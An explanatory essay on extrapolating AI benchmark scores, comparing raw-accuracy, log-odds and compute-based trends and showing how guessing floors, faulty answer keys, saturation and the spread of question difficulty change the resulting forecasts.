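# Choosing the scale for extrapolating AI benchmark scores: raw accuracy, log-odds or compute

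## The same scores can give very different forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems drawn from real reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a model's score is the percentage it fixes. GPQA consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Most benchmarks used in forecasts are scored as percentages like these, so their scores must lie between 0% and 100%.

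Forecasters usually care about the best model available, so they track the frontier score, which is the highest score any model had reached on a benchmark by a given date. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, builds such a record by keeping only the models that beat every earlier release. Plotted against time, a frontier score rises in steps and never falls.

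Nobody has a theory of machine intelligence from which to calculate next year's score on a coding test, so forecasters extrapolate, extending the trend in past scores beyond the data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) defends this as the baseline approach, which is to look at recent growth, investigate its causes, and assume it will continue unless there is some obvious reason why it should not. This requires a trend to extend, and while every model is still guessing at random, it is hard to say how much more computing power it will take for scores to start rising. Once they do, the rise may be short. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that many tests meant to challenge models for years have become saturated within months, with the best scores close to the maximum.

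When a forecaster has only a handful of points, several quite different curves can pass near all of them. The forecast then depends heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses, which is equivalent to choosing the scale on which to draw a straight line.

### Odds, log-odds and the sigmoid

The obvious scale is raw accuracy, where a gain of one percentage point (pp) counts the same anywhere between 0% and 100%.

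The main alternative starts from odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. For a score p, written as a fraction, the odds are p/(1−p). A model that scores 75% gets three answers right for every one it gets wrong, so its odds are 3. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares scores by their odds, giving a model at 50% (one right to one wrong) twice the odds of a model at 33% (one right to two wrong).

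Log-odds, also called the logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p/(1−p))

Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors.

| Score | Right : wrong | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 : 19 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 : 3 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 : 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
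| 90% | 9 : 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 : 1 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 : 1 | 99 | 4.60 |

In the last column, going from 50% to 75% covers 1.10 log-odds units, while going from 95% to 99% covers 1.65. The second gain is larger on this scale even though it is only four percentage points, compared with 25 for the first. It also removes a larger share of the model's errors, cutting them to a fifth, while going from 50% to 75% halves them.

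To convert log-odds x back into a score, the forecaster uses the inverse formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its graph is an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, or logistic curve, which rises slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. A forecast that is a straight line in log-odds is therefore a sigmoid when plotted in percentages.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 60% in a year. On the raw scale, the trend is 20 percentage points a year, so the forecast is 80% after one more year, 95% after 1.75 years and 100% after two.

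In log-odds, the same history is a rise from −0.41 to +0.41, a gain of 0.81 a year. This is equivalent to the odds growing by a factor of 2.25, from 2 to 3 at a score of 40% to 3 to 2 at 60%. At that rate, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 3.4 after another year, which is a score of 77%, and to 7.6 after two years, which is 88%. The forecast does not reach 95% until about 3.1 years after the 60% score.

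If the frontier score on a harder benchmark has risen from 5% to 10% in a year, a linear extrapolation of raw accuracy adds 5 percentage points a year and reaches 50% in 8 more years. In log-odds, the same rise is from −2.94 to −2.20, a gain of about 0.75. At that rate, the score reaches zero log-odds, which is 50%, in about 2.9 years.

| Years after the last score | 40% → 60%, raw | 40% → 60%, log-odds | 5% → 10%, raw | 5% → 10%, log-odds |
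|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 120% (impossible) | 94% | 25% | 51% |

Log-odds therefore forecast faster progress than raw accuracy does from low scores, and slower progress near the top. Preferring them doesn't make a forecaster optimistic or pessimistic about AI in general, because they give an earlier date for reaching the middle of a hard benchmark and a later date for reaching the top of an easier one.

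The slope of the sigmoid explains the pattern. If log-odds rise by k a year, the score rises at a rate of k × p × (1−p). With the k of 0.81 from the first example, that is about 20 pp a year at a score of 50%, 7 pp at 90%, and less than 1 pp at 99%. When the forecast covers the same length of time as the history, the two scales agree if the latest score is 50%. For example, a benchmark that went from 30% to 50% in a year is forecast to reach 70% a year later on either scale. Over the same horizon, the log-odds forecast is higher than the raw-accuracy forecast if the latest score is below 50%, and lower if it is above 50%.

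After one year, the two forecasts in the first example are only 3 percentage points apart, and one unusually good or bad model release could hide a gap of that size. Early agreement with the data is therefore weak evidence for either scale.

### Three separate decisions

A forecaster can independently choose the limits of the score, the scale of the vertical axis and the quantity on the horizontal axis. People arguing about whether AI progress is "linear", "exponential" or "S-shaped" often don't separate these three choices.

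Hyndman (2014), in *Forecasting within limits*, keeps a forecast of any quantity x between a lower bound a and an upper bound b by transforming x to ln((x−a)/(b−x)), extending the trend on that scale, and transforming the result back. Hyndman's example is the price of a dozen eggs, held between 50 and 400 cents. For a benchmark, a and b are the limits of the score, which need not be 0% and 100% because guessing can raise the lower limit and faulty questions can reduce the upper one. Setting these limits is a separate choice from the vertical scale, which depends on whether one extends x directly or transforms it first. The formula doesn't determine what goes on the horizontal axis.

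A score near either limit carries little information. Epoch AI explains in an introduction to its method for combining benchmarks that really bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, and very good and extremely good models both score 100%. Where a sigmoid is steep or flat depends on its limits, and the crossover at 50% is really the halfway point between them.

Besides raw accuracy and log-odds, the vertical scale can be the logarithm of the score p. Some charts in public debate use this scale in effect, by drawing exponential growth in the score itself. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from March 2026, examines four such charts by the management professor Ethan Mollick. One covers GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI work with that of human experts. Its exponential curve fits the five data points closely and doubles every 237 days. The curve stood at 87%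 on March 5 and would have passed 100%, the maximum possible score, around April 21. Exponential growth in the odds, which is a straight line in log-odds, avoids this problem because the odds can grow without limit while the score stays below 100%.

The essay is right that a percentage cannot keep growing exponentially, but it does not follow that the charts are evidence of slowing improvement in AI. In the 40-to-60 example, the log-odds line gains the same 0.81 every year, while the yearly gains in percentage points shrink from 17 to 11 to 6 because the score cannot exceed 100%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the same point about nearly saturated benchmarks. It also cautions that equal steps in any transformed score, including log-odds, need not be equal steps in capability. Log-odds may well still be a better scale for predicting scores.

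Sigmoids are also fitted to measures with no built-in maximum, which can cause confusion. One such measure is the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data, and its forecast is very different from that of METR's own exponential. This sigmoid does predict that progress will level off, and the point where it does so has to be estimated from the data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that placed the bend too early, citing the next model released after the analysis. The dispute has little bearing on benchmark scores, whose upper limit is known from the start.

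Time is the simplest choice for the horizontal axis. The usual alternative is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters plot it on a logarithmic scale because it spans many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) plots overall performance against compute and finds a fairly smooth relationship, consistent with an S-curve. Some methods link compute to score through loss, a model's average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as training compute grows. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text in the first stage of training, before a later stage teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage.

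Extrapolating against time or against the logarithm of compute gives similar forecasts as long as compute grows at a steady rate. *AI in 2030* estimates that compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Suppose that compute grew 4.5-fold during the year in which the score rose from 40% to 60%, and that growth then slowed to a doubling each year. A straight line fitted to raw accuracy against time still reaches 80% after one more year. A straight line fitted to raw accuracy against the logarithm of compute reaches 80% only after another 4.5-fold increase in compute, which now takes about 2.2 years. Both forecasts use the same vertical scale and have the same limits.

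In that report, Epoch AI rescales each score so that 0 is random chance and 1 is perfect performance, then fits a sigmoid to the rescaled scores over time. The fit doesn't include training compute.

### A score on a date, or the date of a score

Forecasters can use the same curve to predict the best model's score on a given date, such as the end of next year, or when some model will reach a given score. They have asked both questions about RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning problems. The starting code scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1, and models can score higher than 1.

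Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. The RE-Bench score was about 0.6 when the survey began, the median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) instead forecast when RE-Bench would reach saturation, which they defined as a score of 1.5. They fitted a logistic curve to the record of high scores and got a date sometime in 2026. They did not know the scale's upper limit and assumed it was around 2.0. Changing that limit by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. They call this a small effect, but half a year is a large part of a wait of only one or two years. Their final judgements, which drew on more than the curve, differed by more. Jurkovic's 80% range ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031.

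Survey forecasts are human judgements, and only some respondents seem to have had a curve in mind. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected fast progress because scores were on the "steep part of the s-curve". The frontier score was then 71.7%, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. A sigmoid between 0% and 100% is steepest at 50% and about a fifth less steep at 72%, so a forecaster who assumes an S-curve should expect gains to shrink from there. However, one overshoot of 7 percentage points is little evidence about the respondents' reasoning.

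Forecasts of dates are often more fragile than forecasts of scores because a small difference in score shifts the date a lot wherever the curve is flat. The shift in the date is roughly the shift in the score divided by the slope. On the log-odds curve of the 40-to-60 example, one percentage point shifts the date by about 19 days at a score of 60% and about three months at 95%. At low scores, the raw-accuracy line is the flatter one. The two forecasts for the 5-to-10 benchmark differ by only 4 percentage points after a year, but their dates for reaching 50% are five years apart.

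The threshold matters as much as the scale. With the same two scores, 40% and then 60%, the raw-accuracy and log-odds forecasts for reaching 75% are about five weeks apart. For 99%, extrapolating raw accuracy gives 1.95 years and extrapolating log-odds gives 5.2 years.

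## Setting the floor and the ceiling: guessing, wrong labels and unsolvable questions

Log-odds stretch both ends of the score range, so a forecaster has to set the floor and ceiling before fitting a trend. Near the top, a small error in the ceiling causes a large error in the trend. If faulty questions limit the highest possible score to 93%, a model at 92% can gain only one more percentage point, but a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% would put the remaining gain at eight.

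The normalised score builds the limits into the calculation:

normalised score = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score a model with no relevant ability would get, such as 25% for guessing among four options. The ceiling is the highest score a fully capable model could get. The rescaled score, (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor), runs from 0 to 1. Its log-odds are ln((score − floor)/(ceiling − score)), which is Hyndman's formula for a bounded quantity. Epoch AI rescales scores this way before combining 59 benchmarks into one index, and lowers the ceiling where it knows a benchmark's error rate.

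### A rise from 90% to 92%

Suppose the frontier score on a four-option benchmark goes from 85% to 90% in one year and to 92% in the next. The floor is 25%. The ceiling is 100%, or 93% if faulty questions lower it.

| | Log-odds, ceiling 100% | Log-odds, ceiling 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 85% | 1.39 | 2.01 |
| Score of 90% | 1.87 | 3.08 |
| Score of 92% | 2.13 | 4.20 |
| Gain in the first year | 0.49 | 1.06 |
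| Gain in the second year | 0.25 | 1.13 |

With a ceiling of 100%, the yearly gain halves and progress seems to be slowing, but with a ceiling of 93%, the second gain is slightly larger than the first and the apparent slowdown disappears. The results differ because the ceiling determines how many errors are treated as avoidable. Going from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of the avoidable errors if all ten missing points are achievable, but two thirds if only three are.

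The choice of ceiling greatly affects log-odds gains for scores close to it. The gain from 90% to 92% is 0.72 log-odds units with a ceiling of 94%, and 1.64 with a ceiling of 92.5%. If the ceiling is 92% or less, the latest score of 92% cannot be converted to log-odds. The ceiling has little effect in the middle of the range, where a rise from 50% to 60% is worth 0.60 units with a ceiling of 93% and 0.56 with a ceiling of 100%.

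The floor matters in the same way at the bottom of the range. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 35% is 0.23 log-odds units if the forecaster ignores guessing, and 0.77 with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. The floor is usually easy to work out from the answer format. For example, if a fifth of the questions offer five options and the rest need a written answer, blind guessing earns about 4%.

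Weak models can still score below chance because a tempting wrong option can attract them systematically, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Scores at or below the floor have no log-odds either, and a forecaster should leave them out of the trend because they show only that the model's performance had not yet started to rise.

### How faulty questions limit a score

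Label noise, meaning errors in a benchmark's answer key or tests, affects scores differently depending on the type of error. In a benchmark of 200 questions, 10 might have a wrong key and 8 might have two defensible answers, only one of which is in the key. A perfectly accurate model would get credit for the other 182 questions and lose all 10 with a wrong key. It would match the key on about half of the 8 ambiguous questions, adding 4 points on average. Its expected score would be 186 out of 200, or 93%.

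Automatic graders also reject some correct answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". In programming benchmarks, the tests can require details that the task description never mentions, so a valid solution passes only if it happens to include them.

A model can exceed the honest ceiling if it has memorised the faulty answers. In the 200-question example, a model that has memorised the keys to half of the 18 faulty questions would score about 96.5%, and one that has memorised all 18 could reach 100%. Land and Bikel found a possible case among reward models, which developers use to rate other models' answers. One agreed with 78% of the keys that the researchers had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether it had trained on the benchmark's answers or its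 developers had tuned it too closely to such tests. A score above the estimated ceiling therefore does not prove that the estimate was too low.

### What the audits found

MMLU is a four-option test covering 57 academic subjects. Gema and colleagues (2025) checked 5,700 of its questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error, which implies a ceiling of about 93.5%. Land and Bikel cite this audit as evidence that label errors can change the ranking of models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, which left only a few points of usable range.

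The makers of GPQA Diamond tried to exclude bad questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they selected 198 of 448 questions, keeping those that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Some faults probably remain. The benchmark catalogue LabIndex reports Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would put the ceiling at about 92%. Land and Bikel flagged 6 of the 165 questions they analysed, using only the pattern of models' answers. That would put the ceiling at about 96%, but they did not verify the flags on this benchmark because that takes expert knowledge.

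The highest score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. If 16 questions are invalid, this model matched the answer key on at least 7 of them. Memorisation could explain that, but so could luck. If each invalid question has two defensible answers, a model choosing between them at random would match the key on about 8. A forecaster who sets the ceiling at 92% because of the 8% estimate is therefore probably setting it too low.

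Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level multiple-choice and short-answer questions. In 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. It estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers to these questions. If all of those answers are wrong, the ceiling on scores in these subjects is about 71%. This figure can't be applied to the whole exam, because a mathematics answer can be wrong in different ways from a claim about a protein. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, called HLE-Diamond.

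OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of those 500, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the benchmark.

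The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one particular implementation. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution with a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.

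If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems, the ceiling would be 83.6%. OpenAI's choice of sample is reasonable for estimating this ceiling, because a problem that o3 solves consistently does not lower scores, even if it is faulty. However, OpenAI calls the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted. If all 31 are among the 82, a model with that kind of knowledge could reach 89.8%.

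OpenAI says progress has slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That rise is 0.35 log-odds units if the ceiling is 100%, 0.59 if it is 89.8% and 1.25 if it is 83.6%. The slowdown in percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown in ability. The higher scores may also reflect more memorisation, which no choice of ceiling can correct for.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had the highest error rate. Its first three tiers run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the fourth contains research-level problems. An early second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers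 1-3 (v2)*, the errors affected 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

For the old version, Epoch AI uses error rates of 43% for the first three tiers and 40% for the fourth, which imply ceilings of 57% and 60%. A forecaster who relied on the early check would have set the ceiling at 95%. A score of 50% on the first three tiers would then have a normalised value of 0.53, compared with 0.88 when the ceiling is 57%. After the correction, Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on the fourth tier, according to the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), far above the old ceiling of 60%. Joining old and new raw scores into one series would therefore show a jump caused by the correction, not by better models.

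| Benchmark | Estimated share of faulty questions | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4% to 8% | 92% to 96% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only chemistry and biology | 29% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| FrontierMath before correction, Tiers 1–3 | 43% | 57% |
| FrontierMath before correction, Tier 4 | 40% | 60% |

These ceilings assume that a model gets no credit on faulty questions. The true ceiling is higher if models sometimes match a wrong answer key by luck, and lower if the auditors missed errors. The corrected FrontierMath should have a ceiling close to 100% if few errors remain.

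### Estimating a ceiling

Expert re-marking is the most direct method, but experts overlook faults. FrontierMath's early reviewers checked a random subsample, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 5% and 42%. They probably missed most of the errors or applied a looser standard. Errors can go unnoticed even in public problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a formula in the first public example that made no sense as stated, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake.

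Experts also make mistakes, so when an expert disagrees with the answer key, either could be wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people answer each of 315 simple questions. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to human error and 4 to faulty questions or keys.

It takes less work to start with the questions that all strong models miss. If the models also agree on another answer, the answer key may be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests this on medical questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor and a second reviewer whose task was to defend the published key. On 94 questions, all twelve models missed the published answer and at least eight agreed on another one. The two reviews rejected the key on 59 of these (63%). They upheld the key on the other 35, where the models may share a misconception. Counting all 94 as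 faulty would overstate the errors in this group by more than half. The reviewers were also AI models, so they may share some of those misconceptions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar check on statistics exams. A manual review of the questions that at most one model answered correctly confirmed two wrong answer keys. The other questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model could not see. The check also misses any wrong key that several models have memorised, because the question no longer looks difficult.

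Land and Bikel use agreement among models more systematically. They collected answers to 20,986 questions from 114 models of very different strength. For each question, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer as a function of a model's general ability:

P = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a × (ability − b))

Here c is the question's floor, d is its ceiling, b is its difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The researchers then fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the second fit is better, stronger models are *less* likely to agree with the answer key, which suggests that the key is wrong. A separate AI-based check also flagged the key as wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions.

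This works better than counting how many models miss a question, because the strongest models start to succeed on a hard question but not on one with a wrong key. The method fails when weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. It also needs models of widely varying ability. With only seven models, the share of correct flags among the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review a question, and don't change the key on that basis alone.

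A forecaster can avoid some of this work by using scores on a corrected subset, which keeps only the questions that passed an audit, and setting the ceiling near 100%. However, audits can miss errors. *Fantastic Bugs* reports further invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU's high-school mathematics section, even though other researchers had already cleaned both. Removing questions can also make the test easier if auditors look mainly at questions that models miss, because they then remove more of the hard ones.

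No method gives an exact ceiling, so it is safest to run the forecast with several plausible ones. The best score so far sets a lower limit on the ceiling, unless memorisation or luck has inflated that score. A forecaster can also estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the scores, but this works poorly before they have begun to level off. If changing the ceiling by one point shifts the forecast date by years, the benchmark has too little range left to forecast from.

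### When the best models score the same

A benchmark can stop separating the best models before anyone knows its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models. They require both that the differences between the top models are too small to be statistically reliable and that their scores are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

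They measure this with an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. They divide the gap by its estimated standard error, the size of difference to expect from a limited number of questions, to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread apart.

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, classed there as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but that difference alone was not statistically significant. In a regression covering many properties at once, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, although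 only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results, which makes small gaps look much less meaningful than the usual formula would. For example, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. At scores around 80%, that gap gives an index of about 0.99 with the square root and about 0.77 with all 500 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same saturation category out of five. The formula also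 explains part of the link between small test sets and saturation, because fewer questions mean a larger standard error.

A high index is a reason for forecasters to be cautious about the data, but it can't be used to estimate the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% would also get a high index, even though a new kind of model could still score much higher. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. This is fine for comparing current models but would be useless in a log-odds forecast, because it puts the latest frontier score exactly at the limit.

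### High scores can hide unreliable answers

Even with a sound answer key, a score near 100% can hide large differences between models. Most benchmarks count how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times.

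The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. On the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Giving one model more time to reason also raises its strict score more than its single-try score. Between low effort and its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score rose about 3 points, from 94.9% to 97.8%, while its strict score rose about 18 points, from 74.3% to 92.4%. A chart of single-try scores would therefore understate the improvement in reliability.

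Some of this widening is arithmetic, since a model fails a family if it fails any one of 16 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of success, a model would pass only about 70% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model misses on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes gets right.

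Wrong answer keys do not seem to explain many of these failures. Before running the test, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 candidate families because of ambiguity, faulty keys or other defects. An AI audit judged only 3% of the remaining wrong answers possibly correct. That figure averages all 18 models, and the share could be higher among the best model's few mistakes. The researchers also selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not measure how reliable models are on ordinary requests.

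A forecaster with access to repeated runs can use a stricter measure to get more range out of a nearly saturated benchmark. This measure needs its own ceiling because label noise affects it more. In the earlier 200-question example, an accurate model agrees with an ambiguous key half the time on one try, but it agrees on all four independent tries only one time in 16, so the ceiling falls from 93% to about 91%.

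## Extrapolating in raw accuracy or in log-odds

After setting the floor and ceiling, the forecaster has to choose a scale for the score. A frontier score plotted in percentages usually curves even when the models improve at a constant pace, because a benchmark has more questions at some difficulty levels than at others. The distribution of difficulties determines the shape of the curve, and therefore the scale on which the trend is straight. All scores in this section are normalised.

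### Why scores bend

Suppose that one number describes a model's ability and another, on the same scale, describes each question's difficulty. A model solves every question whose difficulty is at or below its ability and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of questions at or below that level, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function, F:

score = F(ability)

If the best model's ability rises steadily by v units a year, a plot of the frontier score against time has the shape of F. The score's yearly gain is v times the density of questions (the share of the benchmark per unit of difficulty) at the model's current ability, so the score rises faster when more questions are close to that level of difficulty.

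If the difficulties are evenly spread, the score gains the same number of percentage points every year until it reaches 100%, so the trend is a straight line in raw accuracy.

If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with centre m and width s, then F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x−m)/s)). The log-odds of the score are then (x−m)/s. They rise by v/s each year, so the trend is a straight line in log-odds. The line is steeper for a benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty, because s is smaller. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) interprets the slopes of its fitted sigmoids as reflecting the spread of task difficulty.

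If the difficulties follow a normal distribution, the score is Φ((x−m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(score) is called the probit of the score, and the trend is a straight line in probits.

The scores alone cannot show how question difficulty is distributed. A straight line in log-odds could come from logistic difficulties and steadily rising ability, or from evenly spread difficulties and ability that rises quickly at first and then slows. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), drawing on research on human test-takers, describes the difficulty of test questions as roughly log-normal, with a long tail of very hard ones. If ability on that scale grows exponentially, its logarithm rises steadily and the score is a straight line in probits. If ability grows linearly instead, the score slows down much more near the top. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good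 y-axis* similarly argues that Epoch AI's capability index, which rises roughly linearly, and METR's time horizons, which rise exponentially, show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

A forecaster doesn't need to separate the two. The forecast only requires the combination of ability and difficulty to continue as before.

### A ten-question benchmark

Suppose ability starts at 1 in year 1 and rises by 1 each year. One benchmark has ten questions with evenly spaced difficulties of 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. Another has ten questions whose difficulties cluster around the middle, roughly following a logistic distribution: 0.6, 2.4, 3.4, 4.1, 4.7, 5.3, 5.9, 6.6, 7.6 and 9.4.

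| Year | Score, even difficulties | Score, bunched difficulties | Log-odds of the bunched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 7 | 70% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 8 | 80% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | not defined |

The models improve at the same pace on both benchmarks. On the bunched one, the score rises by two questions a year in the middle and by at most one a year towards either end. Its log-odds rise in a roughly straight line, with some unevenness because each question is worth ten percentage points.

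A forecaster in year 6 draws a line through the scores from years 4 and 6. On the even benchmark, extrapolating in raw accuracy correctly gives 80% for year 8 and 100% for year 10, while log-odds give 77% and 88%. On the bunched benchmark, raw accuracy gives an impossible 110% for year 8, while log-odds give 93%, close to the true 90%.

### What breaks each line

Both forecasts depend on assumptions about questions no model has solved yet. Extending a line in raw accuracy assumes that these questions are as densely packed along the difficulty scale as the ones models have just solved. Extending a line in log-odds assumes that the density is proportional to p × (1−p), where p is accuracy, so questions become sparser above 50% accuracy in the same way that they became denser below it.

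A cluster of very hard questions makes the log-odds forecast too high. If we raise the difficulty of the bunched benchmark's three hardest questions to 14, 15 and 16, the scores up to year 6 don't change, so the log-odds forecast is still 93% for year 8 and 99% for year 10. But the actual score stays at 70% until year 14. Extrapolating raw accuracy does even worse, since its forecast passes 100% before year 8. Until models begin to solve the hard questions, the plateau looks just like a 70% ceiling caused by a faulty answer key.

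Some benchmarks do have many questions beyond current models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 questions that combine several kinds of thinking, reports that many of its questions have a difficulty above the ability of the strongest model setup tested. When every model fails a question, the results show that it is hard but not how much better a model would have to be to solve it.

The score follows a step when the questions fall into two separate groups by difficulty. Suppose five questions have difficulties evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.8, and the other five from 8.2 to 9.8. The score is 30% in year 2, 50% from year 3 through year 8, 80% in year 9 and 100% in year 10. Extrapolating from years 2 and 3 predicts a year 5 score of 90% in raw accuracy and 84% in log-odds, but the true score is 50%. Extrapolating from years 7 and 8 predicts no progress on either scale, although the score doubles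 by year 10.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, looked for such gaps in 25 benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of models of varying strength, and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In eight benchmarks, the largest gap between neighbouring questions covered at least 10% of the range. Small benchmarks naturally have larger gaps, and the five largest in the 30-question AIME 2025 mathematics contest covered 49% of its range. But HumanEval, which has 164 short programming tasks, had one gap that covered 16.5%.

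A raw-accuracy line forecasts too little progress when a benchmark has very few easy questions. On the bunched benchmark, the score rises only from 10% to 20% between years 1 and 3. Extending that line gives 35% for year 6, half the true 70%. A line in log-odds gives 46%, which is closer but still far too low, because scores based on one or two solved questions give a poor estimate of the slope.

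### Real models are less predictable than the threshold

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) partly support the threshold assumption in *ZipBench*. They say that models with the same accuracy tend to give nearly identical patterns of right and wrong answers when the questions are ordered by difficulty. But models also get some questions right on one try and wrong on the next. In Humanity's First Exam, such questions accounted for about half of the models' shortfall on the strict reliability measure.

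Sun and colleagues therefore use a gradual threshold, in which the chance of a correct answer is a sigmoid of ability minus difficulty. The score is the average of these sigmoids across questions. If every question had the same difficulty, the score would itself be a sigmoid, and its log-odds would rise linearly with ability.

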